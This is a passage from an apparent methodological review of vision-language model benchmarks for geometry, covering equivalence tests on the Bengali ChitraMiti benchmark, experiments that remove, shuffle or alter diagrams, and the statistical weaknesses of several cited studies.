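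Four of the five models answered more textbook problems from the description than from the diagram, by 3.2 to 7.8 points. GPT-4o-mini did better from the diagram, by 1.2 points, or six problems. Diagram gains on the textbook set range from −0.4 points for LLaMA-3.2-11B to 3.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four of the five gains are positive, but this is only weak evidence that the diagram helps, since all five models answered the same 500 problems.

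### How an equivalence test works

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference at all. A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference or that the sample is too small to reveal one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) illustrates this with the heart rates of two small groups, which did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). If the true difference were zero, a difference at least this large would occur 28% of the time. The data also failed to rule out a difference of more than three beats per minute, the largest the paper treats as unimportant in this example, so they showed neither that the groups differed nor that any difference was unimportant.

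The usual equivalence test is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". The researcher chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter. They then test two hypotheses, one that the true difference is at or above the margin and the other that it is at or below minus the margin. If they can reject both, they conclude that the true difference lies between the two limits.

The ChitraMiti researchers chose a margin of 5 points and compared the combined condition with the description-only condition. Every model answered the same problems in both, so they could use the paired form of the test. Each problem gets a difference of 1 if the model is right only in the combined condition, −1 if it is right only in the description-only condition, and 0 otherwise. Let *n* be the number of problems, *b* the number with a difference of 1 and *c* the number with −1. The discordant items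 are then the *b* + *c* problems on which the two conditions disagree, and the formulas are:

*d* = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

*SE* = √( ((*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*²) / *n* )

Here *d* is the diagram gain as a fraction and *SE* is its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in *d*. The two conditions are equivalent within 5 points, at the 5% level, if

(*d* + 0.05) / *SE* > 1.65 and (*d* − 0.05) / *SE* < −1.65.

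This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval, from *d* − 1.65 *SE* to *d* + 1.65 *SE*, lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. The two accuracies alone are not enough to run the test, because the standard error depends on the number of discordant items.

For Gemma-4-26B on the test set, the equivalence holds however the answers in the two conditions overlap. The model got 340 of the 1,000 problems right in each condition, so *d* is zero. Even if it solved 340 problems with the diagram and a completely different 340 without it, the standard error would be √(0.68/1,000) = 0.026, and 0.05/0.026 is 1.9, above the threshold of 1.65.

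### Gemini 2.5 Flash on the textbook problems

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 142 textbook problems with both the diagram and the description, and 125 with the description only. The difference of 17 problems, or 3.4 points, is 1.6 points below the margin. The result passes the test only if the standard error is below 1.6/1.65, or about 0.97 points.

At least 17 items must be discordant, because a difference of 17 requires at least that many problems to change from wrong to right. Solving the formula for *b* + *c* gives an upper limit of about 24, but the total must be odd when the difference is 17, so the actual limit is 23. The model could therefore have solved 20 problems only with the diagram and three only without it. If it had solved 21 and four, the result would not have passed the test.

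So few changes would be remarkable. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed copies, which store the same model less precisely to save memory. In the median comparison, one version was right and the other wrong on 12% of the items. In the quarter of comparisons with the least disagreement, the figure was 6.4% or lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have to stay at or below 4.6% even though only one of its two prompts includes a picture.

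The same calculation for the other models shows how much room each has on the textbook set.

| Model | Diagram gain (points) | Most discordant items that still pass | As a share of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4 | 23 | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.0 | 37 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.4 | 62 | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 177 | 35.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | −0.4 | 194 | 38.8% |

On the textbook set, LLaMA-3.2-11B and GPT-4o-mini would probably pass the equivalence test. Gemma-4-26B is borderline, and the other two would pass only if the diagram barely changed which problems they solved. The researchers say they ran the test for each model on each benchmark, but the appendix describing the procedure gives no p-values for the textbook set. The 95% intervals for that set extend about four points on either side of each accuracy. The claim of equivalence is therefore well supported for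 Gemma-4-26B on the test set but unproven for at least two models on the textbook set.

*MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, is a similar case. With 530 dialogues in each condition, it found a difference of 2.1 points between two conditions (90% interval −2.0 to 6.2) and could not show equivalence within 5 points (p = 0.119). The test treated the two sets of dialogues as independent, which usually widens the interval, but the difference was also smaller than the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

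### How many problems an equivalence test needs

The number of problems needed depends on how often the model's results differ between the two conditions, which researchers can roughly estimate in advance from the accuracies. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time in each condition. If its successes in the two conditions were independent, it would be right in exactly one of them on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of problems. In practice, a model tends to solve the same easy problems both times, which lowers this share. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the general formula, which represents this overlap as a correlation. With equal accuracies, a correlation of 0.5 halves the share, to 21%.

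The next choice is the power of the test, which is the probability that it will confirm equivalence when the two conditions really are equivalent. The customary target is 80%. When the true difference is zero, the number of problems needed is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (share of discordant items) / (margin)².

The 1.645 comes from testing at the 5% level. The 1.282 comes from the 80% power, which leaves a 20% chance of failure, split into 10% for each side because chance can push the result over either limit. With 21% discordant items and a 5-point margin, *n* is 8.57 × 0.21/0.0025, or about 720. With a 3-point margin, it is 8.57 × 0.21/0.0009, or about 2,000.

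Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, uses this form of the calculation, and Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, also splits the 20% when the true difference is zero. Singh does not split it and uses 0.842 in place of 1.282. That would give about 520 problems for the 5-point margin, but the test's power would be only about 60%. Singh's published sample sizes are therefore too small for the stated 80% power.

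The two ChitraMiti benchmarks compare as follows, again assuming 21% discordant items and no true difference.

| Margin | Power with 500 problems | Power with 1,000 problems | Problems needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 57% | 93% | about 720 |
| 3 points | practically 0% | 33% | about 2,000 |

Only the test set is large enough for the 5-point margin, and neither it nor the textbook set is large enough for a 3-point margin. With 500 problems, the 90% interval extends about 3.4 points on either side of the observed difference, so it cannot fit inside a 3-point margin even when the observed difference is zero.

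These figures are the most favourable because they assume that the diagram makes no difference. If it adds 2 points, the true effect is only 3 points below the 5-point margin, and the test needs about 1,440 problems for the same power.

### Is five points a small difference?

The researchers acknowledge that the conclusion depends on the margin and refer readers to an appendix for results at a stricter 3-point margin. That appendix explains the 5-point test and breaks the results down by difficulty and topic, but it doesn't include the 3-point results.

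A margin should be small compared with the effects that matter in the same study. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also sets a margin of 5 points, for differences in a score called fidelity deviation among eight "ceiling" models. But it justifies the margin by the gap of 30 to 48 points between those models and a "high-fidelity" group. The study plan also included repeating the test at 3 and 7 points.

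In ChitraMiti, the effects are much smaller. Adding the description to the diagram raised Gemma-4-26B's accuracy on the test set by 5.3 points and LLaMA-3.2-11B's accuracy on the textbook set by 4.8 points. A margin of 5 points would therefore treat an effect about as large as the description's as negligible. The margin is also nearly a third of the 16.2% that LLaMA-3.2-11B scored on the test set with both sources. Singh's audit suggests that ChitraMiti is still more careful than usual, since none of the 16 equivalence claims about compressed models that Singh examined stated a margin in advance.

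An overall difference of zero can also hide differences that cancel. Gemma-4-26B's results on the test set by topic show this.

| Topic | Problems | Combined (%) | Description-only (%) | Difference in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 234 | 59.0 | 53.4 | +13 |
| Triangles | 92 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 0 |
| Composite figures | 459 | 27.2 | 27.7 | −2 |
| Quadrilaterals | 123 | 13.0 | 17.9 | −6 |
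| Coordinate geometry | 92 | 12.0 | 17.4 | −5 |

With the diagram, there were 13 more correct answers on circles and 13 fewer on the other topics. Differences of this size easily arise by chance across five topics, so the circle result, though the largest, is only suggestive. Still, the overall equivalence does not rule out that the diagram helps with circles and hurts on other topics. The researchers note that the differences for circles and coordinate geometry exceed the 5-point margin, and conclude that the equivalence persists in the larger groups of hard and composite problems.

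### Numbers and relations in the description

To find out which parts of a description the models use, the researchers made two reduced versions of the descriptions for the 1,000 test problems. One kept the numbers, such as lengths and angles, and dropped the relations, such as which lines are parallel. The other did the reverse. All five models scored higher with the relations than with the numbers, by 1.4 to 3.9 points.

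The 1.4-point advantage is small. It amounts to 14 of the 1,000 problems, which could be chance for one model taken alone. Chance is less likely because all five models lean the same way, but they answered the same problems, so their results are not independent. One version of the study's abstract mentions an advantage of more than 12 points. This figure appears to compare the full description with the numbers-only version, so it measures what the models lose without the relations, not how much more useful relations are than numbers.

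Under this reading, the two results are consistent. If a model loses 12 points when only the numbers remain, it must lose at least 8 when only the relations remain, because scores on the two shortened versions never differ by more than 3.9 points. Both kinds of fact matter, as they do in the circle problem. Models may score slightly higher with relations alone because the question itself sometimes supplies a number. In a separate test of whether models check the text against the diagram, the researchers replaced relations with false ones and found that the models often followed the false text.

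### Training on ChitraMiti

The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the 11,231 training problems. They used QLoRA, a method that saves memory by training only a small set of added parameters. With the diagram only, the model's accuracy rose from 12.7% to 34.2% on the test set and from 9.6% to 23.6% on the textbook set.

The trained model gained 21.5 points on the test set and 14.0 points on the textbook problems, about 65% as much, although the textbook problems have scanned diagrams and come from a different source. It beat Gemma-4-26B's 28.7% on the test set but scored well below that model's 35.0% on the textbook set. The researchers take the transfer as a sign that the model learned patterns of reasoning rather than quirks of the training set.

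The gains may also have a simpler explanation. The untrained model scored very low, and training may have taught it to answer briefly in Bengali and in the expected form. That skill would help on the textbook problems even if the model had not become better at reading diagrams. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have to test the trained model on the questions without the diagrams. They trained only this one model and say that the gains may not hold for larger models or other designs.

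### Weak points of the design

The study did not test the models on the question alone, so it has no baseline for measuring how much the diagram or description helps. This matters most for GPT-4o-mini, whose textbook scores (28.6%, 28.0% and 27.4%) are nearly the same whichever input it receives. The model may have read the diagram and the description equally well, or it may have used neither. The second is plausible because the researchers classify 181 of the 500 textbook questions as definition questions, which a model may be able to answer without seeing a figure.

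*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from 13 tasks and found that scores on three hardly changed. On a multiple-choice task about volumes with a fixed layout of options, Gemma4-31B got every answer right without seeing an image. ChitraMiti asks for open answers, so a model cannot rely on the position of an option, but it can still benefit if the question is familiar.

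The researchers discuss whether the models had memorised problems. Most of the models scored higher on the textbook problems than on the test set, and the textbooks are public, so the models may have seen the questions in training. The researchers reply that the test set's diagrams are synthetic and that the equivalence also holds there. This only partly answers the concern, because the test problems came from real school problems in collections that were public before several of these models appeared. Translation into Bengali makes exact recall less likely, but a model may still recognise a problem it has seen in English.

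The limit on the length of answers may be a larger problem. The researchers allowed 64 tokens and asked for the answer without reasoning. This makes geometry problems with several steps hard to solve, because language models usually work through the steps in the text they write. MiMo-VL-7B, which could write out its reasoning, solved every problem in the source collection at least once in eight attempts. Sun, Xu and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens when they tested Qwen3-VL-8B, and it scored 79.4% on WeMath and 51.4% on MathVision, two other benchmarks of mathematics problems with images. The 64-token limit probably explains part of the gap between these scores and its 29.8% on ChitraMiti, but the problems and languages also differ.

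For the textbook set, the limit may even cut off correct answers. The reference answers in that set are sentences that average 164 characters, so a model can write a typical one in full only if its tokens average more than 2.5 characters. Tokenizers often split Bengali text into shorter tokens than that. A short answer can still be correct, but a model that starts with a full sentence may be cut off before it gives its result.

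Some descriptions may also contain part of the solution. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is instructed to include side lengths that are "given or derivable". For a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, it may therefore add that the third side is 5, which may be the answer. It is also told not to include values that are not marked in the diagram, so some descriptions may include derived lengths and others may not. A derived length helps in the combined and description-only conditions but not in the diagram-only condition. This widens the modality gap and makes the diagram less useful when the description is also given.

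Low accuracy makes equivalence easier to find, because a problem that a model fails with and without the diagram counts as a difference of 0, and such problems make up most of the data. On the test set, Gemma-4-26B failed 66% of the problems in each condition. If it cannot solve most of these either way, a margin of 5 points over all the problems allows a difference of about 15 points over the third that it can solve. Equal scores are also possible when the descriptions lack necessary facts, if the model cannot get those facts from the diagram either. The researchers list low accuracy and their reliance on a model as judge as limitations, but do not discuss how low accuracy affects the equivalence test.

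Some of the textbook results are also hard to reconcile. All five models failed 325 of the 500 problems in the diagram-only condition, so at least one model solved each of the other 175. Gemma-4-26B solved exactly 175, so it must have solved every problem that any of the other four solved. Models from different companies rarely overlap so completely. The accuracies by topic are also doubtful, since Qwen3-VL-8B's 31.4% on the 40 triangle problems would be 12.56 problems. Averaging over several runs could explain the fraction, and a mistake in the tables could explain either result. The breakdowns therefore deserve less trust than the overall accuracies.

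The researchers also limit their conclusions to Bengali and plane geometry. The models tested are another limit, because none of the five is among the strongest of late 2026 and all had to answer without the written reasoning that newer models depend on.

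## Taking the diagram away or swapping it for a random one

ChitraMiti required a written description of every diagram. It takes less work to delete the diagram, keep the published text and measure how a model's accuracy changes. On mathematical problems, the results range from a loss of 42 points to a gain of 28. A related experiment leaves the test unchanged but trains the models on the wrong diagrams. The results disagree mainly because the benchmarks differ in how much of the diagram their texts repeat, and partly because some of the tests have faults.

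### What the remaining text decides

The quantity these studies measure is

*Removal cost* = accuracy with the diagram − accuracy without it

The drop in accuracy when the diagram is removed equals the diagram gain only if the text is a complete description. Published problem texts range from complete descriptions to bare questions, as three versions of the circle problem illustrate.

| Text that remains | Fact that only the diagram shows | Angle ABC without the diagram |
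|---|---|---|
| A, B and C lie on a circle with diameter AB. Angle CAB measures 35 degrees. Find angle ABC. | None | 55 degrees |
| A, B and C lie on a circle with diameter AB. Find angle ABC. | The 35 degrees | Anything between 0 and 90 degrees |
| A, B and C lie on a circle. Angle CAB measures 35 degrees. Find angle ABC. | AB is a diameter | Anything between 0 and 145 degrees |

When the diagram is removed, even a solver who reads diagrams perfectly loses nothing if the text is complete. If the text leaves out the 35-degree angle, every solver has to guess. If it leaves out only the diameter, a solver may still answer 55 degrees, because school problems about a triangle in a circle often involve a diameter.

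Some problems in real benchmarks can be solved from the text alone. *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two angle bisectors of a triangle ABC meet at O, angle A is 110 degrees, and the task is to find angle BOC. The other two angles add up to 70 degrees and their halves to 35, so angle BOC is 180 − 35 = 145 degrees. For the paper's own benchmark, HC-M3D, annotators deleted the 110 degrees from the text so that a solver has to get it from the figure.

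A rough formula shows what else affects the cost. Let *s* be the share of problems with a complete text, *r* the share a model solves when it has all the facts, *g* the share it gets right by guessing when it lacks one, and *v* the share of diagrams from which it reads the missing fact correctly. Assume that the diagram makes no difference where the text is complete. On the other problems, the model's accuracy without the diagram is *g*. With the diagram it is *r* when the model reads the fact correctly and *g* when it does not. Therefore

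*Removal cost* = (1 − *s*) × *v* × (*r* − *g*)

Suppose a model solves 80% of problems when it has the facts and otherwise guesses correctly 25% of the time. If it reads every diagram but 90% of the problem texts are complete without one, removing the diagrams lowers its accuracy by 0.1 × 1 × 0.55, or 5.5 points. If it reads only one diagram in ten but just 10% of the texts are complete, its accuracy falls by 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.55, or 5.0 points. A small drop can therefore occur because the benchmark does not need its diagrams or because the model cannot read them.

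### One model on five benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, on five benchmarks with and without the images. Accuracies are in percent.

| Benchmark | With the image | Without the image | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQA | 58.9 | 57.7 | 1.2 |
| MATH-Vision | 15.5 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| MathVerse | 46.8 | 25.4 | 21.4 |
| MathVista | 53.1 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| WeMath | 68.3 | 33.9 | 34.4 |

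Every row shows results for GPT-4o, but GeoQA alone would suggest that the model hardly uses images, and WeMath alone would suggest the opposite.

The influence of the text is clearest on MathVerse. Liu and colleagues used 3,940 MathVerse questions, which matches 788 problems in each of the five versions that include a diagram. Four of those versions leave facts out of the text. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's score by 21.4 points across all 3,940 questions, but by only 6.5 points in *Guided Verifier*, where the text was complete.

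Liu and colleagues argue that models can answer many benchmark problems from the text alone, and GPT-4o's accuracy on GeoQA fell by only 1.2 points without the diagrams. This small drop is better evidence that the 2024 model could not use the diagrams than that the problems do not need them. The students whom Chen and colleagues tested on GeoQA scored 63.0% from the text alone and 92.3% with the diagrams, so many of the texts are incomplete or much harder to use without the figure. GPT-4o did almost as well as the students from the text alone but 33 points worse with the diagrams.

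Liu and colleagues also tested language models that cannot take images. On GeoQA, Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 68.0%, the same as G-LLaVA, a vision-language model trained on geometry. On WeMath it scored only 32.9%, compared with 39.3% for G-LLaVA and 68.3% for GPT-4o with images. A high score from a text-only model proves that a solver can get many answers without the diagram, but not that a vision-language model gets them in the same way.

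### Texts that give the curve but not the numbers

*FormalAnalyticGeo* introduced AnalyticGeo7K, a set of 7,043 problems about curves designed so that removing the diagram should lower scores sharply. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the problems under instructions to put each fact in either the text or the diagram, but not both. The text gives the equation, the type of curve and the named relations, while the diagram gives concrete numbers, such as a point's coordinates or a line's slope. Without the image, scores fell from 73.1% to 42.0% for GPT-5.2, from 77.6% to 36.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 72.0% to 38.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

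These are large drops, but a model that lacks a necessary number should score close to zero on open questions. One of the good examples in the instructions explains part of the remaining accuracy. The ellipse x²/9 + y²/4 = 1 has a chord AB through its right focus, and the question asks for the perimeter of the triangle formed by A, B and the left focus. The diagram shows that the chord has slope 1, but the perimeter is 12 whatever the slope, because it is the sum of the distances from A and B to the two foci, and these add up to 6 for any point on the ellipse.

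Another example in the instructions does need its diagram. A point P lies on the parabola y² = 4x, and the task is to find its distance from the focus. Without the diagram, the distance could be any number from 1 upwards. The diagram shows P at (4, 4), so the distance is 5.

Some of the published sample problems can be solved from the text alone. In one, a circle with centre (0, 3) and radius 3 crosses the parabola x² = 4y at A and B, and the task is to find the length AB. Substituting 4y for x² in the circle's equation gives y = 2 at both points, so AB = 4√2, or about 5.66.

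GPT-5.2's results by type of question fit this explanation. Accuracies are in percent.

| Quantity to find | With the image | Text only | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 81.3 | 35.8 | 45.5 |
| Chord length | 64.1 | 20.0 | 44.1 |
| Perimeter | 76.4 | 50.7 | 25.7 |
| Area | 68.0 | 44.6 | 23.4 |
| Angle | 79.8 | 62.8 | 17.0 |

The length of a chord usually depends on its slope or position, which the text should leave out, but a perimeter may not depend on either. GPT-5.2 also did better from the text on ellipses (57.0%) than on parabolas (29.0%), where the shortcut using two foci does not exist.

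The formula gives a rough estimate of how many texts are complete. If GPT-5.2 never guessed right, its 42.0% came entirely from problems with complete texts. It solves at least 73.1% of problems when it has the facts, so between 42% and 57% (42.0/73.1) of the texts are complete. Lucky guesses would lower both limits. About half of the problems may not need the diagram, although *FormalAnalyticGeo* states that dividing the facts between the text and the diagram ensures that a solver needs both.

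Software measured the test's reference answers on the rendered diagrams, and in a checked sample of 164 problems, 17.7% of these answers were more than 5% away from the exact value. The test accepts only answers within 1% of the reference, so it marks some correct solutions wrong both with and without the diagram, which makes the drop in accuracy from removing the diagram look smaller. GPT-4o's text-only score of 18.8% also seems to come from only 64 problems, with 12 correct answers, because those counts fit all ten of its published text-only percentages. Its fall from 23.2% with the image is therefore too uncertain to interpret.

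### A benchmark on which models improve without the image

Removing the diagram appears to help in *MathSight* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a set of 661 university-level problems with figures, collected from a company's unpublished documents. Five graduate students redrew each figure by hand, and the researchers also photographed printed copies. Qwen3-VL-235B, Alibaba's large open vision-language model of 2025, solved 40.85% of the problems with the original figures and 50.53% without any image. Its score without images was higher than GPT-5's score with the figures (45.39%).

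The 50.53% is the same vision-language model's score. Its text-only counterpart, Qwen3-235B, scored about 24%. Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison with a much smaller pair of models. Accuracies are in percent.

| Model and input | Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, no image | 50.53 | 61.72 |
| Vision-language model, with the image | 40.85 | 33.74 |
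| Language model, with a caption | 28.74 | 25.42 |
| Language model, text only | 24.05 | 24.66 |

Wang and colleagues infer that the image distracts the models, but a difference in the prompts or the scoring between the two conditions is a more likely explanation. Taken at face value, the right-hand column means that a model with 3 billion parameters solved 61.72% of mostly graduate-level problems without seeing the figures, far ahead of GPT-5 and of a related model almost 80 times its size. The model is unlikely to have memorized the answers, because the problems were not public. The percentages correspond to 334 and 408 of 661 problems, so the researchers seem to have scored both models on the whole set.

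Other results in the paper also vary without an obvious reason. Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning solved 35.55% of the problems with the original figures and 42.36% with photographs of printed copies, which add no facts. If scores can differ by 6.8 points without any added information, a difference of 9.7 points is weaker evidence than it seems.

On 82% of the problems, GPT-5 was either right with all three kinds of figure or wrong with all three, and the researchers take this as a sign that models do not really look at the figures. But a model that reads figures well would also give the same answer to an original and a faithful copy. The comparison can distinguish a model that reads figures from one that ignores them only if the figures contain different facts.

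*MathSight* is also weak evidence about geometry, because 543 of its 661 problems (82%) are calculus. Calculus problems often define a curve or region by a formula. The figure then only illustrates the text, and removing it should have little effect on accuracy.

### Training on the wrong diagrams

Liu and colleagues also altered the images during training. They rebuilt four mathematical vision-language models, G-LLaVA, Math-LLaVA, MAVIS and MultiMath, from the same language model and vision encoder, so that the models differed mainly in their training data. The models learned first to connect images with captions, then to answer general questions about images, and finally to solve mathematical problems with diagrams. In the last stage, each model got the correct diagrams, the same diagrams shuffled among the problems, or no diagrams.

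For comparison, the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5, a general model with no mathematical training stage, on everyday images in the same three ways. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, on VQAv2 and MMBench, two tests with questions about such images.

| Model and test | Correct images in training | Shuffled images | No images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMath on GeoQA | 74.4 | 76.5 | 70.3 |
| G-LLaVA on GeoQA | 68.0 | 71.0 | 68.2 |
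| MAVIS on GeoQA | 70.6 | 70.4 | 66.1 |
| Math-LLaVA on GeoQA | 57.4 | 56.6 | 56.9 |
| Math-LLaVA on MathVista | 45.3 | 34.4 | 36.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2 | 79.2 | 46.2 | 60.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 on MMBench | 66.8 | 26.6 | 54.3 |

MultiMath scored slightly higher on GeoQA after training on the wrong diagrams. The 2.1-point difference is about 16 of the 754 test problems and could be chance, especially since the researchers trained each model with a single random seed. The general model lost 33 points on VQAv2, and shuffled images lowered its score more than no images did. Liu and colleagues conclude that mathematical models make little use of images.

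The mathematical models had already trained on correct everyday images for two stages before the researchers introduced wrong ones, so they could keep whatever skill in reading images they had. The general model apparently had no earlier practice at answering questions about correct images. This difference in timing may explain part of the contrast between a loss of 33 points and a gain of 2. The experiment tests what the models learned about diagrams in the mathematical stage, not whether a finished model uses the diagram it is given.

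The effect of shuffling also varies by test. On MathVista, where GPT-4o depended heavily on the images, shuffling the diagrams lowered Math-LLaVA's score by 10.9 points and MultiMath's by 9.5. On WeMath, it lowered the four models' scores by only 4 to 5 points, although GPT-4o depended on the images even more there. The mathematical stage taught the models something about images, but this barely shows in their GeoQA scores.

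Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests a possible reason. They changed the order of the answer options and asked the models again. MultiMath got 74.4% of the GeoQA problems right in the original order, but only 7.1% right in both orders. If it had chosen at random among four options the second time, it would have been right both times on 18.6% (74.4 × 0.25). The fall was much smaller on MathVerse (from 48.1% to 36.6%) and MathVista (from 55.0% to 44.4%).

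A score below random guessing suggests that MultiMath had learned which letter to give for a familiar kind of problem and kept giving it after the correct answer had moved. If so, its GeoQA score measures something other than geometry, which would explain why wrong diagrams in training did little harm. A fault in the reordered test could also explain the 7.1%. The other three models also scored at or below random guessing on GeoQA, which fits either explanation.

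### Coordinates in place of a drawing

Researchers can also move the diagram's facts into the text as coordinates. *NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026) does this with 2,500 simple problems, such as whether three points lie on a line or where two lines cross, and compares three versions. In the first, the text lists the coordinates of every point. In the second, an image shows only the labelled points on a grid, and the text names the lines to imagine between them. In the third, the image shows the complete figure and the text contains only the question. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

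The paper states that full figures consistently beat both other versions. Its own averages across models, in percent, are less clear.

| Category | Coordinates in the text | Points only | Full figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing areas | 55.1 | 33.6 | 50.6 |
| Basic coordinate tasks | 32.4 | 19.2 | 53.4 |
| Circle properties | 59.4 | 51.5 | 71.0 |
| Elementary calculations | 26.1 | 38.3 | 33.7 |
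| Reflections and rotations | 12.1 | 27.9 | 18.6 |
| Parallel and perpendicular lines | 51.6 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| Special lines in a triangle | 32.8 | 57.3 | 42.8 |
| Simple circle properties | 35.2 | 47.6 | 39.4 |
| Symmetry | 65.4 | 50.0 | 68.9 |

Scores are highest with full figures in three of the nine categories, with the points-only version in four and with coordinates in two. The unweighted average across categories is 47.6% for full figures, 41.6% for points only and 41.1% for coordinates. For parallel and perpendicular lines, where the answer is yes or no, scores for all three versions are at the level of random guessing.

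The comparison between text and images also mixes different models, because language models without vision answered the text version, and the same models answered only the two image versions. A full figure can make an answer visible at once, and with it Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025, rose from 51% to 100% on whether three points lie on a line. The ban on written reasoning probably hurt the text version most, because finding a perimeter from coordinates takes several steps of arithmetic. In one of the detailed tables, LLaVA-Mini's full-figure results are identical in all 13 columns to Qwen2.5-7B's text results, so at least one row must be a copying error.

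*NoReGeo* therefore supports the limited claim that complete figures help small models with some quick judgements. The figures contain the answers in a usable form. Abdullaeva and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, without changing the encoder. The classifier correctly answered 92.6% of yes-or-no questions about complete figures, across eight kinds of question.

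### How newer models answer without an image

Work from 2026 shows that newer models still answer many visual questions without the image, though most of it concerns subjects other than geometry. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six general and medical benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The models often described an image they had not been given and reasoned from it.

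This ratio overstates what a model can do without the image, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scores 70% on these questions with the image and 50% by guessing at random without it keeps 71% of its accuracy.

The raw scores for MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 university-level questions from many subjects, are easier to interpret. Without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 49.6% correctly, GPT-5.1 47.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 44.6%. With images, they scored 68.0%, 76.0% and 81.0%. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them. It gained 36.4 points from the images, about twice the 18.4 points that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro gained.

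The prompt also changes the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they asked the question as if the image were there. On MMMU-Pro, it was more accurate in 23 of 30 subjects when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. The researchers suggest that the model picks up hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it could see. The drop in accuracy from removing a diagram therefore depends on whether researchers tell the model that the diagram is missing, which makes results from different studies harder to compare.

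Researchers have begun to use such tests to clean benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that at least one tested model answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro. This rule also discards questions that a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently among four answer options, the rule would remove 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, of the questions by chance.

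In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) use a stricter criterion. They gave five of the smaller models of 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and collected eight answers from each model to every question. They removed a question if the average accuracy exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes-or-no questions. Random guessing rarely exceeds these thresholds across 40 answers. They still removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7%. Text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro.

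The 18 benchmarks include MathVista, MATH-Vision and DynaMath, which contain some geometry. After this step and two others, which removed very easy and faulty questions, the average score of 27 models fell by 22.5 points on the mathematics and science group but by only 8.6 points on visual logic puzzles. The larger drop reflects the removal of easy questions as well as questions that do not need the image.

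The strongest commercial models are still tested without images less often, partly because of cost. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) ran its no-image test on six open models and left out commercial ones because of their price. For geometry, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 have been tested without diagrams on AnalyticGeo7K, but these models date from late 2025, and stronger models released since may lose more or less accuracy without the diagram.

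## Changing the diagram or the text while the other stays the same

Removing a diagram takes facts out of a problem, so accuracy may fall only because the problem can no longer be solved. Altering the diagram avoids this, because every version still has an answer. Suppose the text of the circle problem is "AB is a diameter. Find angle ABC", and the drawing labels angle CAB as 35°, so the answer is 55°. If a second drawing changes the label to 50°, the answer becomes 40°. The text is the same in both versions, so anything a model gets from the wording, from memory or from a habit of guessing stays the same. A model that answers 55° both times is not responding to the change in the label.

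An alteration can also make the diagram and the text contradict each other. Suppose the answer is 90 degrees minus angle CAB, and the text gives that angle as 35 degrees while the diagram labels it 50 degrees. An answer of 55 degrees then comes from the text, and 40 degrees from the diagram. Removing the diagram can't show which source a model uses when the two conflict, because only the text remains.

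When only the diagram changes, a model may repeat its answer because it ignored the diagram, or because it processed it but missed the change. A model that changes its answer may have gone from one wrong answer to another.

### A similar diagram with a different answer

HC-M3D, Liu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, contains 1,851 multiple-choice problems, mainly in plane geometry, from GeoQA, MathVista and a Chinese website of school problems. Annotators checked whether each problem needed its diagram and rewrote those that did not. For 429 questions, they also supplied a similar diagram that changes the correct answer. In one example, point A moves to another place on a circle and the correct option changes from D to A. In another, points G and H swap places, and GPT-4o fails to adjust its answer.

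Liu and colleagues report four measures:

- *Overall accuracy* is the share of all 1,851 problems that the model solves.
- *Paired accuracy* is the share it solves of the 858 problems that make up the 429 pairs.
- *Both correct* is the share of the 429 pairs in which it solves both problems.
- *Agreement* is the share of pairs in which it gives the same answer to both. Lower is better, because the correct answers differ.

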